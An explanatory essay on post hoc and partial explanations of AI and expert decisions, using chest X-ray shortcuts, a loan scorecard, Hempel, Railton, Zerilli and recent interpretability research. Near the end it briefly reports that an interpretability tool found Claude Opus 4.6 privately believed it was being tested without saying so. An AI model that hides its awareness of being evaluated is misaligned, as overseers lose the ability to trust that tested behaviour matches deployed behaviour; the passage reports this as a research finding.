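# Post hoc and partial explanations of AI and expert decisions, and whether they justify belief

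## What it means to explain a decision

An explanation of a decision is an account of why it came out as it did. Doctors, judges and engineers routinely explain their own decisions, and researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (AI) build software that generates explanations for the decisions of AI systems. Both kinds of explanation are usually post hoc, meaning they are given after the decision, and partial, meaning they cover only some of what produced it. Philosophers, computer scientists and physicians disagree about whether such an explanation gives anyone a good reason to believe what the expert or the system concluded.

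A physician orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. An AI system reads the image, classifies a small shadow in the right lung as cancer, and recommends a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. The physician had thought the shadow was an old scar. Next to the system's output (whatever a system or expert delivers, such as a diagnosis, score, answer or recommendation), she sees the X-ray with a coloured patch over the shadow and a line of text about the shadow's irregular edge. She has to decide whether to believe the system.

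### Three questions about one output

She might be asking why the system produced this output, whether the patient really has cancer, or whether she is justified in believing so given what she knows now. People use "why?" to ask more than one of these questions, and the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished two of its uses in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants to know the cause. Someone who asks why after hearing "He must have died of a heart attack" wants evidence for the claim before accepting it.

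Hempel also thought the two uses were connected, in that a good explanation of a fact supplies possible grounds for believing it. An account of the system's workings explains why the word "biopsy" appeared on the physician's screen, but she can already see that it did. She needs grounds for believing something about the patient's lung, and the explanation helps with that only if whatever caused the system's output is also a sign of cancer.

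An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made without giving any reason to believe the decision is correct. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) uses the example of a classifier that seems to distinguish cows from camels but actually distinguishes meadows from deserts, so it labels a cow standing on sand "camel". The explanation "because of the sand" is correct and predicts how the classifier will label the next picture, but it gives no reason to think the animal is a camel. Even when the animal is a camel and the output is therefore correct, the inference from sand to camel is just as bad.

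Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, so a drain in a chest X-ray strongly suggests that somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a neural network scored 0.940 at detecting collapsed lungs on images with drains and only 0.770 on images without. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) If such a model flags a collapsed lung "because of the drain", the physician has a true account of the output, but she has learned about a colleague's earlier diagnosis and very little about the current state of the lung.

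Models vary in how much they rely on drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all but one of the models it compared performed better on images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP themselves and measured a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812, but their labels were poor. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but visibly contained one.

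The experiment in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of the physician's shadow. The researchers took X-rays with no recorded disease, used an image generator to add a single finding such as a lung mass, and ran four existing diagnostic models on the originals and the altered copies. Two radiologists judged 745 of 800 altered images realistic. In every model, adding one disease shifted the scores for others, and even in the model least prone to this, a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings, including hernia. Part of the shift may be legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart as well, without being instructed to. Still, "the hernia score is high because there is a mass" would be an accurate explanation of the score but almost no evidence of a hernia.

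Someone can also have good reason to believe a decision without knowing why it was made. When the laboratory examines the tissue, the physician will learn whether the patient has cancer, but not why the system flagged the shadow. If, as some philosophers hold, a long record of being right is enough, she may also have good grounds for believing the system without any explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that critics of explainable AI object on these grounds that even an exact replica of the system's reasoning would not show that the user ought to accept the output.

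That objection is right, but it does not make explanations irrelevant to belief. *Reasons* (2014), on the theory of argument, points out that explanations and justifications are judged by different standards, and that the same reasons can sometimes meet both. For example, an irregular edge is a recognised warning sign of lung cancer. If the irregular edge led the system to its output, then it both explains and supports that output.

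### Why modern systems are hard to explain

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had led it to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A neural network has no handwritten rules to list. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how a training algorithm starts from an initial set of weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels on a collection of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until it has a set that works.

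The set is too large for anyone to hold in mind at once. The image network in MedCLIP is a standard type with more than 20 million weights, and even an X-ray scaled down to 224 by 224 gives such a network about 50,000 pixels to process.

The network is also non-linear. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a toy system scored shadows by adding 2 × density to 3 × irregularity of the edge, with both measured from 0 to 1. A fully irregular edge would add 3 points to any shadow's score. If the score were instead 5 × density × irregularity, a fully irregular edge would add 5 points for a shadow with density 1 but only half a point for one with density 0.1. When both factors are at their maximum, the score is 5, and setting either to zero removes all 5 points, so each factor seems responsible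 for the whole score. There is no longer a single answer to how much the edge mattered. A person can still understand a two-factor system by reading its formula, which suggests that non-linearity is mainly a problem when the system is also large.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose working they cannot follow. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a network is, mathematically, fully open to view, since an engineer could print out every weight and every multiplication, but nobody can generally read the printout as reasoning about lungs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) separates models that are too complex for anyone to follow from models that outsiders cannot follow because a company keeps them secret. A program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is one of the secret models.

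Hatherley and colleagues distinguish two things that experts may be unable to explain about a network. Under inference opacity, they cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input, mostly because the network is so large. Under training opacity, they cannot say how the training data produced the weights, because small changes in the data, or just in the order of the examples, can lead to different weights. The training procedure itself is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program its central algorithm themselves. The physician's "why this output?" is a question about inference. How a model came to respond to drains is a question about training, and looking through the training images may help answer it more than looking at the weights.

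Opacity also depends on what the observer knows. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. A table of weights might help an engineer find a fault but would not help the physician. A complete explanation must therefore be true, include everything that mattered, and be something its audience can follow.

### Justified belief, reliability and defeaters

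A belief is justified when a person holds it on grounds good enough to make it reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes such grounds as evidence, reasons or ways of forming beliefs that in some sense indicate truth. They don't have to guarantee it. A traveller who reads on the departure board that a train leaves from platform 4 can reasonably believe it, even if the board is wrong. Similarly, the physician could be justified in believing the system and later learn that the shadow was a scar.

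One common ground for believing a source is its reliability, meaning how often it is right over a stated range of cases. People learn this from ordinary machines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee machine set for seven each morning that delivers only half the time, so its owner soon stops counting on it. The range of cases matters. The same network scored 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on patients without them, and the higher figure would badly mislead a physician looking for undiagnosed collapsed lungs.

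Justification can also be lost. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), someone takes a spoonful from a bowl labeled "sugar" and then tastes salt in the coffee. The label was a good reason to believe the bowl held sugar until the taste defeated it. Information that removes or weakens a justification is called a defeater. Some defeaters support the opposite conclusion. For example, the physician finds an X-ray from six years ago with the same shadow, unchanged, which is not how a cancer normally behaves. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. If the physician learns that the system was responding to a metal marker at the edge of the film, she has no new reason to think the patient is healthy, but the system's output is no longer a reason to think the patient is ill.

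A correct account of a bad inference can therefore affect what the physician is justified in believing by removing one of her reasons, but only if she learns of it. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, a blue light is shining on some widgets, and an observer who does not know about the light believes that they are blue. Her belief can be justified and even true, but many philosophers would still deny that it is knowledge. The physician who has never heard of the metal marker is in the same position.

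### Believing, acting and accepting as fair

Believing the output means believing that the shadow is cancer, or that it probably is, while acting on it means sending the patient for a biopsy. The doctor can do either without the other. She might think cancer unlikely but order the biopsy anyway, because missing a cancer is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Or she might be nearly certain of cancer but hold off, because the patient is frail, has already decided against any treatment, and could suffer a collapsed lung from the needle. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues similarly that no output can settle what to do, however accurate the system, because the choice of treatment also depends on what the patient values.

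Whether a decision is fair or legitimate is a separate question. A bank's model may correctly predict that an applicant will fall behind on a loan, and the applicant may still have a legitimate complaint about the grounds for the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that listing the factors that influenced an outcome does not justify it legally or ethically. People can also ask why the standards are just, how to get an error corrected, and who approved the judgment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further and argues, for credit scoring, that the law should require justification rather than mere explanation. "Justification" there means showing that a decision was right under the applicable rules, not having good grounds for a belief. The dispute over whether post hoc and partial explanations justify anything is chiefly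 about belief, and an explanation could provide good grounds for a belief without answering the applicant's complaint.

"Trust" also has two senses. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it fails to ring, but not betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses this case to introduce the view of Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone means relying on their good will. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Most philosophers in the debate nonetheless agree that trust in persons involves more than reliance. Holm concludes that an opaque AI system, which cannot have the right motives, can be trustworthy only in the sense of being reliable. A physician who asks whether to trust the biopsy recommendation is asking whether to rely on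 it. With a human colleague, the question involves both senses of trust. Lack and colleagues suspect that chatbots blur the distinction because they answer in the kind of language that people associate with an expert.

### Who wants the explanation

Developers want to find faults, so for them a good explanation shows what the system actually used. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that a good explanation of a wrong decision would immediately show a data scientist that the system is poor. It adds that for end users, an explanation of how the model works matters less than information that helps them evaluate the decision. People affected by the decision, such as patients or loan applicants, may also want that information and a way to object.

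The professional user is the main case for the question of belief. The physician, unlike the developer, cannot retrain the model or inspect its weights, and she has to reach a view about this patient today. She knows enough medicine, unlike most patients, to recognise whether an irregular edge is a reason to suspect cancer, but she cannot tell from the screen whether the edge affected the output.

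## Complete explanations and partial ones

With a complete explanation of the system's output, the physician would know whether the shadow's irregular edge affected the output, and what else did. Philosophers of science spent much of the twentieth century working out what such an explanation has to contain. Their answers are easiest to follow with a system small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by three rules. An applicant gets 2 points for every 10,000 of yearly income, loses 3 for every missed payment on earlier debts, and gets 1 for every year in her job. The bank lends to anyone with 10 points or more. One applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has worked in her job for three years, so she scores 8 − 3 + 3 = 8 and the bank refuses her.

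### Hempel's deductive model

In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction whose premises state general laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion states what is to be explained. In the loan example, the premises are the bank's rules and three facts about the applicant, and the conclusion is that the bank refuses her. The rules aren't laws of nature, but they hold for every applicant the bank scores, which is all the deduction requires. Hempel later called an explanation "deductively complete" when its premises logically imply the fact to be explained, exactly as stated.

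People rarely state all the premises of an explanation. Someone who says that the butter melted because it was put in a hot frying pan leaves out the law about butter and heat, but any listener can supply it. Hempel called such explanations elliptic and thought the omission harmless.

Hempel was more worried about partial explanations, where the premises don't fully imply what they are meant to explain, even after the listener has filled in everything obvious. He takes his example from Freud. While making notes one September, Freud wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date. He had few patients at the time, and one had announced that she would arrive on 20 October, so he explained the slip as a wish that the month in between were already over. Hempel grants Freud the general law that when someone with a strong wish makes a slip, the slip will express the wish. Even then, the premises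 imply only that Freud would make some slip expressing his wish, not that he would write that date in that place, so the explanation accounts for less than it seems to.

Some accounts, such as "The computer judged you a poor risk," are too vague to count even as partial explanations. Hempel called such accounts explanation sketches, outlines that someone could develop into explanations by adding detail and testable hypotheses.

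### "Because of the missed payment"

The bank writes to the applicant that it refused the loan because of the missed payment. This is true, since without the missed payment she would have passed. But she would also have passed with a higher income or a longer time in her job:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 8 | −3 | 3 | 8 | refused |
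| No missed payment | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 | approved |
| 10,000 more income | 10 | −3 | 3 | 10 | approved |
| Two more years in her job | 8 | −3 | 5 | 10 | approved |

The letter is therefore a partial explanation. The rules and the missed payment imply only that she lost 3 points, and plenty of people who lose 3 points get a loan. The omission could also harm her, because if she knows only about the missed payment, she may think she has to wait until it drops off her record, when a raise of 10,000 would be enough.

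A loan officer with the file open could read the same sentence as elliptic, because he already has the other two facts. Hempel accepted that no strict test separates elliptic explanations from partial ones. Someone has to judge what the speaker intended and what the listener could take for granted.

Whether an explanation is complete also depends on exactly what it is meant to explain. Hempel imagines a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching alone explains why the rod got longer, but explaining how much longer takes both. Similarly, anyone can deduce the refusal from the information that the applicant earns at most 40,000, has missed at least one payment and has been in her job for at most four years, because those limits allow no more than 9 points. To deduce that she scored exactly 8, they would need her actual figures.

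For the same reason, Hempel thought it pointless to ask for a complete explanation of a whole event. A complete account of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would have to cover the temperature of the lava at every point, every victim, and the books written about the eruption since. People can completely explain only a fact that fits in a sentence, such as that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours. A complete explanation also doesn't have to explain its own premises, because that requirement would lead to an endless regress. The applicant may well want to know why a missed payment takes off 3 points and not 2, but that is a new question.

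### Railton's ideal text and Lewis's causal histories

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, placed accounts on a scale instead of dividing them into explanations and non-explanations. At the top is the ideal explanatory text. For an event with causes, this text would include every link in the network of causes leading up to it, the laws that govern each link, and the mechanisms at every level of analysis. It could be infinitely long. Railton didn't expect anyone to write one, and thought that scientists aim instead to be able to fill in any part of it when asked.

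An actual explanation succeeds to the extent that it gives accurate information about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in that rock" gives one central part of that text but leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works. Railton admitted that he had no way to measure this kind of information. He could say that one explanation gives at least as much as another if it implies everything the other does, but the bank could not use his account to work out what fraction of the full explanation its letter contains. He also had to accept that "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" counts as an explanation of almost anything, though a very poor one.

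The philosopher David Lewis held a similar view. In *Causal Explanation* (1986) he argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner may all contribute to a car crash, and someone who mentions any of them has explained something. On Lewis's view the bank's letter is an explanation, though it gives little information. Hempel would add that the letter is misleading if the bank presents it as the whole reason.

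A complete explanation need not show that the event had to happen. In one of Railton's examples, a herbicide cuts a milkweed's chance of surviving the day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one sprayed plant survives anyway. If the process really is random, the full explanation is that the plant had a 0.05 chance and was lucky. There is no further fact about why it survived and its neighbour didn't. Language models usually pick each word by a random draw from a list of probabilities, so an explanation of why a chatbot used one word rather than another may also end with a probability. (Software normally generates such draws by a fixed procedure, though, so a still fuller account would include the number that started the procedure.)

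### Three marks of a paradigm explanation

A paradigm explanation is true, covers every factor that mattered, and is understandable to its audience. Hempel and Railton define the first two features more precisely.

Truth is the least disputed of these. Hempel discusses a wartime bridge that saboteurs blow up with dynamite just before an atomic bomb arrives. The law that such a bomb destroys such a bridge is sound, and the bridge was destroyed. But "the bomb destroyed it" is false, because the dynamite had already done so. An explanation can fit the outcome and the known laws and still get the process wrong.

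The requirement that an explanation cover every factor comes from Hempel's deductive completeness and Railton's ideal text. But Hempel also pointed out that a concrete event, such as the eruption of Vesuvius, has too many aspects to explain completely. So the requirement has to mean covering every factor that mattered to a stated output, such as a refusal or a recommendation of a biopsy.

Hempel left the audience out of his model of explanation. He knew that an account can satisfy one person and baffle another, and he tells of a man who couldn't understand why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man was satisfied once he learned that the set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. But Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, doesn't vary from person to person, so he classed questions about what satisfies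 a particular person as pragmatic. Other philosophers have tried to account for explanation entirely in pragmatic terms. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports Wesley Salmon's objection that such accounts cannot capture which factors are objectively relevant, and his suggestion that Railton's ideal text could. The physician needs an account that she can follow and that names the relevant factors, since an account that satisfies her may still name the wrong ones.

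### Four ways of being partial

Hempel called an explanation "partial" only when it fell short in one particular way. For AI systems and experts, it is more useful to apply the word to any explanation that leaves out something a complete one would include. There are at least four kinds of omission.

The bank's letter leaves out factors. It mentions the missed payment and omits the income and the years in the job.

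An explanation may instead cover only one case. "Another 10,000 of income would have got you the loan" is true of this applicant but not of someone with the same income and job and two missed payments, whose score would rise only from 5 to 7. Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of the system's general behaviour "global". Many methods for explaining AI systems give local explanations. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes the basic procedure as changing one feature of the input, holding the others constant and seeing what happens to the output. He warns that a pattern found this way around one decision may contradict the patterns that hold for the system as a whole.

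Explanations of neural networks often cover only some of the internal components. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 129 questions with two possible answers each. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced much of the fall to a single "refusal" feature, a pattern of internal activity that helped to turn the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. The effect of this intervention is strong evidence that the feature mattered, but it explains little of how the model knew the right answers to begin with.

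Finally, an explanation may be too coarse. "Your score was below 10" covers all three of the applicant's facts, since they all went into the score, but she can't tell from it what any of them contributed.

The line of text on the physician's screen is partial in all these ways. It mentions only the edge in the image, it concerns only this patient, it doesn't describe how the network detects edges, and it doesn't indicate how much the edge counted.

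### A printout of every weight

The scorecard can meet the whole standard. Its rules fit on an index card, the bank really uses them, and the applicant can do the sum herself. The nearest equivalent for the network that read the X-ray is the engineer's printout of every weight and multiplication. The printout would be true and, by Hempel's standard, complete, because the output follows from it by arithmetic. Reading the network's 20 million weights at one per second would take the physician about 230 days without a break, and she still wouldn't know whether the edge had mattered. At the same rate, reading the weights of a 32-billion-weight language model would take about a thousand years.

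The printout is incomplete by Railton's standard, because his ideal text describes the mechanisms at every level of analysis and the printout gives only the lowest. If a group of units in the network responds to irregular edges, that fact follows from the numbers, but no line of the printout describes it. So the document's length is only part of the physician's problem. An engineer who could read it in an afternoon could answer any question about the arithmetic, but would need to do a lot more research to answer one about edges.

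Zerilli makes a similar point about people. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings and has every member's brain scanned before the vote. Even if the scans were extremely accurate, a resident trying to judge the decision would get far more from being told the two or three considerations that influenced most members, such as protecting the town's recreational facilities.

### Why the three aims pull apart

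Zerilli identifies three aims in explainable AI that correspond closely to the three marks. Completeness means describing all of the system's parts and how they operate. Realism means describing faithfully how the system computes its outputs, and interpretability means that the person affected by a decision can understand the explanation. He argues that nobody should expect to achieve all three together for the most advanced systems.

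He starts with how much of a system a person can take in. A simple linear system like the scorecard is "fathomable", because someone can hold all of it in mind at once. A long list of rules is too big for that but still "intelligible", because someone can inspect it piece by piece. A neural network is only "tractable", meaning that every step is a definite calculation. A complete account of a network is therefore too complex for people to follow, so any account they can follow must leave out most of the network. Such an account is often less realistic too, for example when researchers fit a simple surrogate model to imitate the network and base their explanation on the surrogate.

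The conflict can arise even when the explanation is only a list of factors. Zerilli notes that if a great many features contribute about equally to an output, a short list won't let anyone predict what the system will do, and the full list may be too long to understand.

He doesn't regard this as a failure. He puts human beings in the same class as neural networks, since nobody can fully explain how a judge's brain reached a sentence, and people assess the sentence by the judge's stated reasons. If a machine takes over an official's job, he argues, the same kind of explanation should normally be enough. It should be brief, typically presenting the decision as the result of something like beliefs and goals, and it should let people predict how the system would respond to other inputs. He requires both because a perfect simulation of the system would predict everything it did without helping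 its users understand why. The predictions should be no worse than those people can make from human explanations, though he concedes that it may be impossible to quantify this standard.

An explanation can predict well and still name the wrong factor. Zerilli considers a model that estimates the risk of reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. "High risk because of race" might predict the model's scores well even though race is not among its inputs. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real pattern in the scores. That seems right for someone challenging the model as discriminatory. The physician is in a worse position. "Irregular edge" might predict the system's recommendations only because irregular shadows tend to appear in images from one scanner, and the system is responding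 to the scanner. The explanation would then lead her to see medical evidence where there is none.

Zerilli agrees that some cases need more depth, especially when the system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. In a well-known example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Even a complete account of the model might not explain this correlation, because it would include nothing about the doctors' treatment unless treatment was among the model's inputs.

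### How far complete accounts of large models have got

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply what the printout lacks by working out what the parts of a trained network do and how they combine. For years neurons, the network's individual units, seemed to be the wrong parts to study. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead.

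*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and found that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job.

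Shone and Dunlap (2026) support the general picture with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

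Tests like these are necessary because a description of a network's parts can be convincing and wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

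Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain an output without an account of how the neurons worked together. That account would have to cover many neurons, even if only a few matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse in this sense in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, leaving one permanently active part of the model unchanged, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, that would still mean 12,800 neurons for a single token.

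inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number per token nevertheless grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. If this pattern continues, complete accounts of single outputs will get longer as models grow, however readable each neuron turns out to be.

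Two leading teams no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). That team's main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and the company increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. The change is therefore weak evidence that a complete explanation is impossible,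 but it does mean that nobody using a large model today should expect one.

Some newer tools are designed to give only partial explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary text, and a third model to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the text carries more information about the activity. The texts are readable, but each describes the model's state at one point and omits most of the surrounding computation. The training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions. When the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and hadn't said so, the researchers checked with independent methods.

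## Explanations given after the decision

The line of text about the irregular edge appeared on the physician's screen after the system had classified the shadow, so it is literally post hoc (Latin for "after this"). Lateness alone is not much of a fault, and people who criticise an explanation as post hoc usually mean something worse. They may mean that it comes from a different process than the one that made the decision, or that someone constructed it to fit a conclusion already reached. These properties often occur together, but not always.

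Suppose a bank's computer records each step as it scores a loan application and refuses it. A month later the applicant complains, and a clerk reads the record to her. The clerk is explaining the decision after the fact, but the computer made the record while reaching the decision, and nobody wrote it to defend the refusal. If the record is complete and accurate, the applicant learns as much as she would have on the day of the refusal.

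Suppose a manager wants to hire a friend but has to advertise the job. She writes the selection criteria to match his CV: five years in shipping, fluent Portuguese, a forklift licence. A panel that knows nothing about the friendship applies the criteria honestly, and the friend comes first. "He met the criteria best" is a true account of how the panel chose, but the criteria are a rationalisation, because the manager wrote them to fit a choice she had already made in private. The dates on the documents would not reveal this, since the criteria were written weeks before the panel met. She would have looked for criteria that put her friend first whatever his qualifications were, so his coming first is hardly evidence that he is the best applicant.

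An explanation can also come from a separate process without being a rationalisation. An engineer might cover parts of the X-ray one at a time, watch how the output changes, and report that the system responded to a metal marker at the edge of the film. She could be wrong, since she is inferring how the system works from outside, but she has not tailored her account to support the diagnosis.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) call any explanation that comes from another system, or from an observer with no inside information, "post-hoc rationalisation". They contrast it with "introspective" explanation, which draws on the deciding process itself. This groups the engineer with the manager, which seems unfair to the engineer, but their main worry applies to both. Infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, just as infinitely many curves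 pass through a point, but only one explanation matches what the system did. The user often can't tell which kind of explanation she has. Sheh and Monteath therefore want introspective explanations wherever people have to correct faults or hold someone accountable. For a service robot that has surprised its owner, they would accept any plausible account that fits the behaviour the owner is likely to see.

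### Motivating and normative reasons

When an explanation doesn't match the process that produced the decision, how much this matters depends on whether the listener wants a motivating reason or a normative one. A motivating reason is a consideration that moved the decision-maker. A normative reason is one that counts in favour of an act or a belief, regardless of who noticed it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a blood donation van visits his university, he donates because he knows the service will test his blood and tell him if he has the disease. He could go to his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered. His motivating reason is his wish to find out, together with his belief that donating is an easy way to do so. This reason fully explains his donation but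 doesn't justify it, because he knows the doctor's test would tell him just as much without putting anyone who receives blood at risk.

A reason can also support an act without motivating the person who does it. If John turns out to be healthy, his blood may save a patient's life. That is an excellent reason to give blood, but it played no part in his decision.

A single consideration can be both kinds of reason at once, when someone acts on a consideration because it is a good one. With the X-ray system the two may or may not coincide. An irregular edge is a normative reason to suspect cancer whether or not the network responded to it. For a network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the drain is a motivating reason but hardly a normative one. (A network has no motives in the ordinary sense, so its "motivating reason" can only be whatever in fact produced the output.)

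Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone discovered a hypothesis from what supports it, a distinction usually credited to Hans Reichenbach. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments, and the dream isn't evidence either way. Babic and colleagues give a legal example. The US Clean Water Act protects "navigable waters", and a judge must decide whether wetlands count. A reader can assess the judge's interpretation by asking whether American wetlands connect to rivers, or what the drafters intended. Those arguments are equally good whether or not the judge personally wants to protect wetlands.

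Chemists can ignore Kekulé's dream because they have the experiments. If he had offered only the dream, they would have needed to know how often his dreams were right. The physician may be in either position. If she looks at the image and sees the irregular edge herself, she has a reason to suspect cancer that doesn't depend on how the system works. If the system has picked up a pattern too faint for her to see, she has no such reason, and her belief has to rest on the process that produced the output. A false account of that process could then seriously mislead her.

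### The argument that a justification can come later

Babic and colleagues use the distinction between the two kinds of reason to argue against post hoc methods for explaining AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who ask for an explanation of an automated decision expect motivating reasons, that is, an account of what actually led to it.
2. The standard post hoc methods fit a simple model to the black box's decision afterwards. The simple model shows one way to get from the inputs to the output, which need not be the way the black box took.
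3. These methods therefore don't provide the motivating reasons that they promise.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, and a consideration can count in favour of a decision even if it never moved the decision-maker.
5. So someone can work out a justification after the decision, and it will be none the worse for that.

They conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They add that a reliable and justifiable system can deserve trust even if nobody understands it.

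They mean moral justification. They imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney transplant. A simple model fitted to the algorithm's output might show Tom which of his data were associated with a low position. But an automated approximation doesn't reliably track moral considerations, so it wouldn't show him whether the position was right. To settle that, somebody has to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients, and check that his race or religion played no part.

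Babic and colleagues think that people should review an algorithm's decisions the way an appeals court reviews a trial judge's, by assessing the reasons for them without trying to open the black box. In many American appeals, the appellate judge accepts the trial court's findings of fact and defers to the trial judge on witnesses' credibility. She reads the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and asks whether they are sound. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too ready to believe the police, but that suspicion makes no legal difference. Different legal arguments can lead to the same decision, and the real causes of a decision may be hidden even from the judge who made it.

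The argument is right about timing, since an irregular edge supports a diagnosis of cancer just as well if a colleague points it out a week later. But Step 2 applies only to some methods. An explanation produced by a separate process can still identify what mattered to the decision. For example, Anthropic's researchers did this by suppressing Claude's "refusal" feature and seeing its accuracy recover.

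Several of the paper's own examples weaken step 4, because they suggest that a justification can depend on how the decision was made. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appellate judge. They also imagine a queue in which 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, have the first 50 places, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, have the rest. Tom's place at number 57 seems hard to justify. Yet if a coin toss had determined the order, they say, one could at least argue that the result was fair. In a third example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's tests tend to miss illness in Black patients. In all three examples, the reviewer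 needs to know something about the process to judge whether the outcome was justified. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may draw on the process as well as the outcome, but if so, reviewers will sometimes have to look inside the black box.

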